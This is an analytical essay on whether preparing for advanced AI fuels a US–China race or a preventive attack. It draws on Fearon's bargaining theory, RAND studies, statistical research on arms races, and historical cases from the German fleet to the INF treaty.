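AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. China published its national AI plan in July 2017. Such a plan takes more than two months to draft, so Ke Jie's defeat cannot have caused it. The 2016 match might have helped prompt the plan, and Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo as a sign of American power. But the White House had also published a report on the future of AI in October 2016. AlphaGo probably added urgency to a plan that had several causes.

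It is harder to tell which side is reacting to the other in military planning. Around 2014 the United States adopted its Third Offset strategy, which aimed to widen its technological lead over China and Russia. Xi called for military intelligentization in 2017, so China may have been reacting to the American strategy. But the United States adopted that strategy because Chinese and Russian forces were getting stronger. Each government can blame the other by choosing a different starting date, and the timing cannot show which is right.

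Kot describes how Chinese technology companies rushed to build their own versions of ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and put substantial resources into catching up. These companies were responding to a rival's product, and would have had good reason to do so even if the two governments had been friendly.

The American chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, so they were not a reaction to it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites reporting that traces the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. China's reaction is easier to establish. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium and two other materials to the United States one day after Washington tightened the controls again, and the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

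The effect on Chinese chipmaking is less certain, because China had set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. But Chinese buyers now behave differently when they are allowed to import. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build up its own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes his estimate that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". Companies that turn down better chips presumably expect to lose access to them, or their government does. The controls therefore seem to have strengthened a policy that already existed.

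Two American AI initiatives announced in January 2025 were probably not responses to R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though people often say its release on 20 January shocked Washington into action. President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, on the 21st, but companies do not arrange such projects overnight, so the timing was a coincidence. The timing of his order on the 23rd to draft an AI Action Plan was probably a coincidence too, as American technology shares did not crash until the 27th. DeepSeek may have influenced what went into the plan over the following six months. It did not produce a consistently harder policy on chips, since the United States later agreed to license exports of the H200 chip to China.

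Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is more likely to have changed American behaviour. Zhou reports that it ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. RIA Novosti's *China May Overtake the US in the AI Race, Pentagon Says* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, warned in late August that China could overtake the United States. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Four days later Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. His remark suggests that Chinese models influenced the policy, but the timing alone does not show it, because spying allegations connected with Nvidia had also started an argument within the administration about chip controls.

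These cases suggest that trade restrictions and commercial products draw the quickest and clearest reactions. National plans usually have earlier origins, and governments can cite a foreign breakthrough to justify what they already wanted to do. For the debate over restraint, this implies that China might respond visibly if the United States cancelled a chip control, but Chinese companies would not stop competing for customers because an American data centre was cancelled.

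### Russia

Russia has shown more ambition than capability. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has produced no frontier model, and Western sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips. Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, also lost a data centre in Finland when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024. The parent, now called Nebius, kept the site, which Zhou says can hold 60,000 AI chips. Zhou lists Nebius among the European firms looking for openings in AI.

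Russia is learning about military AI in Ukraine. Scharre told Rodriguez that tens of thousands of drones were in use at the front, but that people still controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not cooperate with each other. Drones have still changed the war by making it hard for either army to gather forces for an assault without being seen. Ukraine also used explosive boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Jamming gives both armies a reason to automate further, because a drone that can steer itself to its target no longer needs a radio link. Russia and Ukraine adapt to each other faster than Washington and Beijing do, but with cheap weapons that do not depend on frontier models.

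Russia therefore matters more as a nuclear power that could feel threatened by whoever builds superintelligence than as a competitor to build it. It may respond to an American or Chinese lead in AI with weapons it already knows how to build, as with the Poseidon torpedo.

### How talk of a race can start one

Suppose neither government has decided to race to build superintelligence, but each hears the other's officials talk about winning. In the RAND example with a disaster cost of 3, a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than about 53 per cent likely to be cautious. If Chinese leaders put that chance at 60 per cent, and a series of American speeches lowers their estimate to 50, accelerating becomes their better choice, even though American laboratories have changed nothing. American officials who saw China accelerate would then feel vindicated. Talk matters less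 in the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, where China would accelerate whatever it expected the United States to do.

American leaders have often talked about AI as a contest in 2026. Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, and Michael said that failing to lead would put American military and economic superiority at risk. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian complains that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. She argues that if both sides treat every advance by one as a loss for the other, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when they need it most.

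Chinese officials use softer language. Xi called in November for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chinese commentators are less restrained. Zhou describes an escalating contest between models, celebrates three Chinese companies' "collective breakout" and tracks how they compare with OpenAI and Anthropic. American officials could cite his writing as evidence that China is racing.

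Words probably matter less than actions the other side can see. Beijing would notice $650 billion of investment and repeated chip controls even if no American said "race". But words affect how governments interpret ambiguous actions, which are common in AI. Zhou reports that Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 per cent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. Americans may see this as a way to share the profits, but Chinese officials who have heard that the United States means to win may see the state taking control of its AI industry, which is how many Americans see China's ties to its own companies.

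Institutions can also produce apparent evidence for a suspicion. Scharre recalled that in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN, which used signs such as the stockpiling of blood to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. The KGB judged its officers by the information they brought in, so they filed worthless reports, and the system processed them as data. An agency that rewards analysts for finding signs of a Chinese sprint could make the same mistake.

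Belief in a race can do damage even if the rival never responds. Scharre fears that armed forces will deploy AI before testing it properly because they think someone else is about to. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from a funding deadline rather than an enemy, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

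Talk of a race does not rule out agreement. The day after meeting Xi in November, Trump said they would "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said both had agreed that people should be involved in any major military decision. But the terms the two leaders now share may make it harder to tell what each country is doing. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September that they had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese plan to put ordinary AI into factories would then be called a plan for super intelligence, which would obscure the distinction between the two on which Lu, Chan and Stokes base their reading of China.

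## Whether preparation makes a preventive attack more likely

Two governments can go to war even when they understand each other perfectly. A government that expects to be much weaker soon may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Whether preparing for advanced AI makes such an attack more likely depends on how the preparation changes the balance of power that each side expects, and on how it changes what an attacker would lose.

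### Why no promise may be good enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is so costly. Fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both sides better off. A declining state should therefore accept a deal if its rival offers enough. But the rival will later be strong enough to demand more than the deal gives it, which is the original form of the commitment problem.

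Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining fails when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. If both are patient, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China are dividing benefits such as trade and influence in Asia, worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all the benefits, but the war would destroy 20 per cent of them. Next year American AI will raise the US chance of winning to 90 per cent, where it will stay.

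If China attacks now, it can expect half of 80 a year for ten years, or 400. If it waits, the most the United States can give it in the first year is the whole 100. After that, the United States could expect 72 a year from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves China at most 28 a year, or 252 over the remaining nine years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 352 to China, so it attacks. Both countries would prefer a fixed split of 45 a year for China and 55 for the United States, which would be worth 450 and 550 over the ten years, compared with 400 each from war. But once the United States could get 72 a year by fighting, it would have no reason to accept 55, and China knows this from the start.

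The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the American chance of winning rose by only five points a year, China could wait a year and still expect 324 from a war, compared with only 72 after the sudden jump. With the gradual shift, the United States could keep the peace by letting China have 76 of the first year's 100 and making a similar concession each year afterwards.

What the two sides would lose by fighting and the terms that China expects later also matter. Good terms would let China keep everything that the two sides save by avoiding war, while the harsh terms that Fearon assumes would give it all to the United States.

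| Share of the benefits that war destroys | China attacks now | China waits and gets good terms | China waits and gets harsh terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 352 | 172 |
| 50% | 250 | 595 | 145 |
| 80% | 100 | 838 | 118 |

In the top row China attacks regardless of the terms it expects, and in the bottom row it never attacks. An all-out nuclear war belongs in the bottom row or below it. Anyone who favours a preventive strike on a nuclear power must believe the fighting would stay limited enough to belong near the top.

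In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear invasion. This is a problem for reassurance, because Beijing could believe an American promise never to attack and still expect to lose every future dispute over trade or Taiwan. Knowing the other side's intentions doesn't help either, since both sides in the model already know them. A smaller shift in power would help. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Sharing the benefits of American AI with China might also make the shift smaller, provided that the United States couldn't later take them back.

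Fearon's historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press harder whatever it had promised, so there was no point in promising. Even in this case, Fearon does not think the preventive motive caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its future power mainly made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

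### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND later published in revised form. Their framework has four variables: the shift in power that a state expects, how well the available kinds of attack would work, how much the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The last variable includes the expectation that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, which is Fearon's fear of a bad peace.

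They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions. Both are judgements about how the variables combine, since there has never been a war over AGI to learn from.

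The second finding is surprising because most of the debate is about a desperate laggard, but the invented numbers support it. Suppose the United States already has AGI and a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and China will catch up next year and make the odds even. Attacking now has an expected value of 720 for the United States, while the best peace available is worth 640. It therefore gains 80 by attacking, compared with China's gain of 48 in the earlier example. A state that already gets most of the benefits is hard to dissuade from attacking, because its rival has little left to offer.

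A state that has AGI also knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to attack with less force, for example by disabling a rival's data centres without bombing them. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast, with weaker weapons, against a country that can retaliate. If this is right, Americans who worry about a Chinese strike on their laboratories should worry at least as much that their own government might attack China when China is about to catch up.

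*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, starts from the same theory by Fearon but is more pessimistic. It finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Much of the disagreement may come from the different technologies they consider. Burdette and Demelash write about AGI, which a country could have for some time without being able to dominate anyone, while the essay is about superintelligence, which would bring a larger and probably faster shift in power.

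Uncertainty about the technology could make a preventive attack more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, suggests that this uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action. It might also make leaders reluctant to take great risks while they cannot tell how big the danger is or how soon it will come.

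### Whether to warn the people who would give the order

Burdette and Demelash expect an attack to be most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. An attack is less likely if leaders think AI will spread slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that falls behind can then hope to catch up.

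*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) suggests that warning governments about powerful AI could itself bring on a war, if a president who understands what AGI could do is more likely to bomb a rival's data centres. This is awkward for Jack Clark because he co-founded Anthropic, which regularly gives governments such warnings. He thinks most people would reply that keeping leaders uninformed is crazy, but he does not consider that reply conclusive.

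Leaders would soon learn about AGI even if nobody briefed them, because they already hear about AI from companies that want investment and from headlines about who is winning. A president who first takes AGI seriously during a crisis will have days to think about it instead of years. Belief in the technology is also not enough to justify an attack. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that the shift in power would be decisive and permanent, that force could prevent it, and that they could avoid a general war. A good briefing would cover all three beliefs, including how quickly a country might rebuild its data centres and how a nuclear power might answer an attack on them.

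This reply works for careful briefings but not for slogans. A leader who is told only that the winner of the AI race will rule the world hears the most dangerous of the three beliefs and nothing to counter it. Warnings about loss of control are harder to classify, because they give a leader a reason to slow down at home but also a reason to stop a rival who won't.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

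The United States twice considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and decided against it both times. After the first Soviet test in 1949, some American officers and officials argued for going to war before the Soviet arsenal grew. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Eisenhower later rejected preventive war as well. The Americans had a large nuclear advantage in those years, but they could have lost Western Europe in a war because the Soviet army was well placed to invade it.

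In 1963 the Kennedy administration explored whether the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear programme, or at least accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

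Israel did attack, destroying the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate, but it then built a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium. That programme was still running when the Gulf War began ten years later. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

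These cases fit the theory fairly well. The two superpower rivals could have done great damage in a war, and in China's case American officials also doubted that the shift in power would be large. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, and each had concentrated its effort in a reactor that a single raid could destroy. Four cases can't establish much, though, and the Iraqi one suggests that even a successful raid may persuade the target to try harder to get nuclear weapons.

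An American or Chinese AI programme is more like the programmes that nobody attacked. Both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a raid would probably delay the programme by only a few years. In the invented example, a raid that delayed the American advantage by two years would let China keep an even share of 50 a year for those two years, instead of at most 28. If China could otherwise expect good terms, and so the full 28, it would gain 44 in total from the raid. If the raid might also start a war in which China would lose 400, the raid would be worthwhile only when the chance of that war was below 11 per cent.

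The facilities are different too. A reactor hidden in the Syrian desert had few innocent explanations, but a data centre that trains a frontier model may also process a bank's payments and store a hospital's records, and an attacker might not know which buildings matter. Companies also put data centres in other countries, so a strike could bring in a state outside the dispute. However, commercial ownership does not protect data centres from attack. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, though it was not trying to stop AGI.

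### What each kind of preparation changes

Faster development raises the risk of a preventive attack if it widens the gap between the United States and China, especially if it does so suddenly. If China kept pace with faster American development, the balance would shift very little, although the other dangers of a race would grow. A two-year American lead like the one Aschenbrenner wants is more provocative. The two countries can adjust to the lead while it grows slowly, but if AI begins to improve itself, the lead could turn into power before they could negotiate a bargain. Chip controls have a similar effect.

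Adopting AI in the military shortens the time between having better AI and being able to win a war with it. When the leading country adopts it, its rival has less time to catch up and more reason to strike early. When the lagging country adopts it, the expected shift in power shrinks, and that country has less reason to attack. Conventional forces that use AI well can also inflict heavier losses on any attacker.

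Means of sabotage are the most worrying preparation where preventive attack is concerned, because they make an attack look easy and likely to work. They also favour whoever moves first, since hidden access may not last. In Fearon's theory, a large enough first-strike advantage can make a peaceful bargain impossible. Suppose each side would win 70 per cent of the time by striking first, and would lose the equivalent of 15 per cent of the prize by fighting. Each would then need at least 55 per cent of the prize to leave the other alone, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Fearon thinks advantages that large are rare, and that smaller ones mostly make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals both sides would accept. Secrecy also makes a bargain harder to reach. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not have shown Russia how it planned to win without weakening the plan. For the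 same reason, a state with hidden access to its rival's computers can't reveal it to get a better deal.

Protecting AI sites mostly lowers the risk of a preventive attack. Like Frelinger and Mueller, Burdette and Demelash favour making these sites harder to knock out, at least if AGI turns out to depend on very large ones. But a rival that watches American data centres move underground over three years knows its chance to attack is disappearing, and if AGI seems close, it might attack before the work is finished. The same construction is much safer while AGI still looks distant, so protection is the clearest case for starting early.

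Contingency planning may make officials more cautious, but it can also alarm a rival. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Jacob Stokes told an online event on 4 September that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures against a Chinese AGI programme. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called it extremely reckless to risk war between nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI.

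The next day Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit back at targets in the United States. He presented this as deterrence and said he did not want a war. Hu holds no government post, and he had called for a bigger nuclear arsenal before. But he was replying to a think tank's proposal for an exercise, which CNAS had published only nine days earlier, and he also said China should keep strengthening its nuclear forces.

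## What earlier arms races show about preparation and war

In 1919 many people blamed the First World War on the arms build-up that had preceded it, and the peacemakers made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. The failure to stop Hitler then seemed to show that failing to arm could also lead to war. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how peace campaigners cited the first lesson during the Cold War and hawks cited the second. Because both sides could find examples, some political scientists decided to count how often arms races had ended in war.

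### Disputes that became wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined which of 99 serious disputes between great powers led to war. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates, so the result would be high only if both had been arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and only three of the other 71. People still quote these figures accurately, but later research makes arms races look much less dangerous.

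Wallace's index multiplies the two states' growth rates, so a one-sided build-up could count as a race. If one state's spending grows by 20 per cent a year and its rival's by 5, the product is 100, the same as if both had grown by 10. Wallace also counted each pair of enemies in the world wars as a separate war, and much of the support for his finding came from these pairs. Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the index, and most of the effect disappeared. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars began without a mutual build-up.

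Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then reran the test with different measures of arms races and different lists of disputes. The link appeared in every test, though it was far weaker than Wallace had found. The table includes one of these results, based on Diehl's measure.

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
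| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl studied only 12 build-ups, so a single extra war would have raised his figure from 25 to 33 per cent. Sample's result changed little when she left out the contested pairs from the world wars. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as harmless were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

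Her later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002), is more relevant to the United States and China. Mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others under almost all conditions, which is worrying because Taiwan is a territorial dispute. After the Second World War, however, the link between build-ups and war disappeared among major powers. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, though major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that a moderate effect of build-ups would be hard to detect.

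### States that arm because they expect to fight

Even a strong correlation would not show that arming causes war, because governments arm when they think war is coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 200 disputes. Forty are bitter and each has a 30 per cent chance of ending in war, while the other 160 are minor and each has a 5 per cent chance, whether or not states arm. If states arm before 30 of the bitter disputes and ten of the minor ones, about 24 per cent of the disputes that follow a build-up will end in war, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. That is almost exactly the gap Sample found, even though arming has no effect in this example. If arming instead reduced the chance of war by a sixth in every dispute it preceded, the first figure would still be about 20 per cent, and arming would still look harmful.

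A second distortion can make deterrence look weaker than it is. All three studies start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether. To address this, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified conventional arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. The result held in a model designed to account for hostility that might cause both the arming and the fighting.

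This is the best statistical evidence against the old maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It is not conclusive, since nobody can measure precisely how much two governments hate or fear each other. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already asked for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, and for better theory about why it should exist. The measures are also too crude to distinguish a fleet that could blockade a rival from concrete that protects a missile, because they show only that two countries were arming quickly. Individual cases are more useful for making that distinction.

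### The German fleet

Germany built its battle fleet partly to deter Britain from confronting it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, thought the fleet could do this without matching the Royal Navy, as long as it was strong enough that Britain would risk crippling losses in defeating it.

Germany set out its naval plans in public laws from 1898 onwards, so Britain knew most of what Germany intended to build but was less sure how fast. In 1909, partly because of a rumour that German yards were secretly ahead of schedule, the British government ordered eight battleships instead of four. Germany turned out to have fewer than the Admiralty had feared. By 1914 Germany had the second-largest navy in the world, but it was still about 40 per cent smaller than Britain's, and Britain had drawn closer to France.

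The German fleet therefore failed as a deterrent and helped create the coalition that Germany fought. It is less clearly to blame for the war itself, because Germany had turned its attention back to its army by 1912 and the crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans. Military Strategy Magazine describes a common view that fear of falling behind the Entente (France, Russia and Britain) drove Germany's key decisions, but that fear, as in Fearon's account of 1914, was mostly about Russia. The naval race had more to do with which side Britain joined.

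### A bomb to forestall a bomb

Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Germany's armaments chief and its nuclear physicists estimated in 1942 that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme that June. The Americans did not know this. The article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead on the evidence they had, but argues that better intelligence might have spared the United States a project that took 0.4 per cent of its output in 1944.

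In November 1944, an Allied team following the armies into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because he no longer saw a reason for the work, but the American bomb project continued. The United States was still fighting Japan, it had already spent most of the money, and some officials were thinking about how a bomb would affect their dealings with Moscow. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

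The Germans knew almost nothing of the Manhattan Project, so it cannot have deterred them. The Soviet Union, then an ally, did know about it, and Soviet spies obtained the design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. A programme meant to prevent Hitler from having a monopoly on the bomb therefore helped Stalin get one sooner. The project is an awkward precedent for the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, because it shows how easily a crash programme can continue after the threat that justified it has gone.

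*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives poison gas in the First World War as another example of a weapon that started this way. Scharre notes that Germany was interested in gas partly because it feared French research. Both sides ended up using it, which added to soldiers' suffering without giving either a significant military advantage.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In 1955 the Soviet air force tried to look stronger than it was by flying a small number of new bombers past the crowd at an air show more than once. Foreign observers took them for a large fleet, and Americans began to worry about a "bomber gap". The bluff led the US Air Force to expand its own bomber force, which peaked at more than 2,500 aircraft, before flights by the U-2 spy plane showed that the gap did not exist.

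Much the same thing then happened with intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production, a presidential advisory panel warned of Soviet superiority in 1957, and American newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers. An internal history, CIA (1975), calls the intelligence estimates of late 1959 the crucial ones in the controversy. For the first time, analysts gave less weight to the total number of missiles than to the number of launchers, which limited how many could be fired at once. These estimates also began a long dispute with the US Air Force over how large a force the Soviet Union intended to build. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign.

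New information settled most of the argument within a year. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) sharply cut the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, later remembered the estimate as "exactly four", a figure writers often repeat. The document does not give that number, but Ellsberg was probably close to the truth, since a later estimate in the U.S. State Department's collection found that the first generation of Soviet missiles never had more than four launchers at one complex. The United States had about 40 missiles ready.

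In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and the following year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference. The United States kept building even after it learned it was ahead. By the middle of 1964 American analysts counted 205 to 235 Soviet launchers, so the Soviet force had become a real threat. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the rapid American buildup hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

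American fear only partly explains what the Soviet Union did afterwards. War on the Rocks cites interviews with former Soviet officials who attributed the Soviet build-up mainly to the commission in charge of arms production, which wanted steady work for its factories and design bureaus. Weak political leaders did little to control it. If that is right, American restraint might have slowed the Soviet programme less than the spiral model predicts.

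The most useful American preparation in this period was monitoring. It also led to a diplomatic setback when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and a summit in Paris collapsed as a result. But satellites soon took over most of the monitoring without entering any country's airspace, and what they found made the panic hard to sustain.

### A secret programme under a ban

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did not provide for inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

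Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when a senior Soviet scientist defected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their abandoned facilities in December 1991.

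The superpowers never fought a biological war, but the Soviet programme did not deter one, because a weapon cannot deter a country that does not know about it. The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens. The case suggests that one side's restraint may not be enough to reassure the other, since the United States had stopped its own programme and people like Alibek did not believe it. It also suggests that a rival's secret cheating does not always lead to disaster. The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades and gained no usable advantage, partly because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

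### Forces that could afford to wait

In 1958, the political scientist Samuel Huntington listed 13 arms races in a study of when a race is a prelude to war and when it is a substitute for one. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted the study three decades later and pointed out that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union had lasted longer than any race on his list. That rivalry ended without a war between the two countries, and many strategists give some of the credit to a particular kind of weapon.

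In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union kept most of their nuclear forces on airfields or exposed launch pads. A surprise attack might have destroyed them, so in a crisis each side had a reason to fire first. In November 1960 the United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear missiles on patrol, and it soon began putting missiles in hardened underground silos. The Soviet Union knew the submarines existed but not where they were, so it had to expect retaliation it could not prevent. It built similar forces over the next decade.

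Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito used this kind of reasoning to conclude that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. Suppose an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of its rival's missiles. If the rival has 20, one survives, and a reckless leader might accept the risk. If it has 400, 20 survive, and no sane leader would attack. Cutting both arsenals from 400 to 20 would bring them into the dangerous range. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticises their model for its questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like. The example has the same weakness because it leaves out accidents, which become more likely with more weapons.

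Historians also dispute how safe the two governments felt. In a *Book Review Roundtable*, Thomas Mahnken describes Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* as a challenge to Cold War theories about mutual assured destruction. The challenge has some merit. The US Navy learned to follow Soviet submarines, and both countries built missiles accurate enough to threaten silos, which would have made little sense if they had thought the stalemate was secure. Submarines and silos made a first strike less attractive, but they did not end the competition, and luck also helped prevent a nuclear war.

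### Missiles with an offer attached

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and offered talks that could make the deployment unnecessary. The Soviet Union therefore knew four years in advance what NATO was preparing and that talks could prevent it.

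For years the policy seemed to be failing. Huge crowds protested in Western Europe, and when the first missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Some of the new missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and a NATO exercise that month alarmed at least some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how alarmed they were. Yet in December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty abolishing all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

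Supporters of NATO's decision point out that Moscow gave up the SS-20 only once it could get something in return. Sceptics credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending. He accepted terms that his predecessors had rejected while facing the same missiles. Both explanations are probably needed. The deployment gave the United States something to trade, but it had produced no treaty by the time Gorbachev took over, and a different Soviet leader might have responded with more missiles. NATO's offer to negotiate also mattered, because without it the Soviet Union would have had no agreed way out. Treating the outcome as proof that pressure works would be unwise, given how dangerous 1983 may have been.

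### Which races are worth running

These cases do not support a general rule for or against arming. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, proposes a better test, which is whether a build-up is the state's best way to protect itself in its situation. If it is, the state should arm even if doing so might provoke a war, because its alternatives are worse. A build-up that fails this test, which he calls suboptimal, makes war more likely for no good reason.

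An arms race may make sense even for a state that wants only security if attack has the advantage over defence, if a declining state faces a rising one, or if a new technology wipes out the leader's existing advantage. Britain wiped out its own advantage in 1906 by launching HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete. Britain then had to build more ships of this kind to restore its lead, whatever it thought of Germany's intentions.

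According to a review for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Glaser examined the German navy and army before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War, and concluded that nearly all the states had armed in ways that damaged their own security. The reviewer thought his reasoning sound but doubted that cases of roughly equal great powers could guide small and middle-sized states. A more basic problem is that historians know things that governments did not. The Manhattan Project was a sensible choice in 1942, but it would have looked wasteful to anyone who knew that Hitler had no serious plan to build a bomb.

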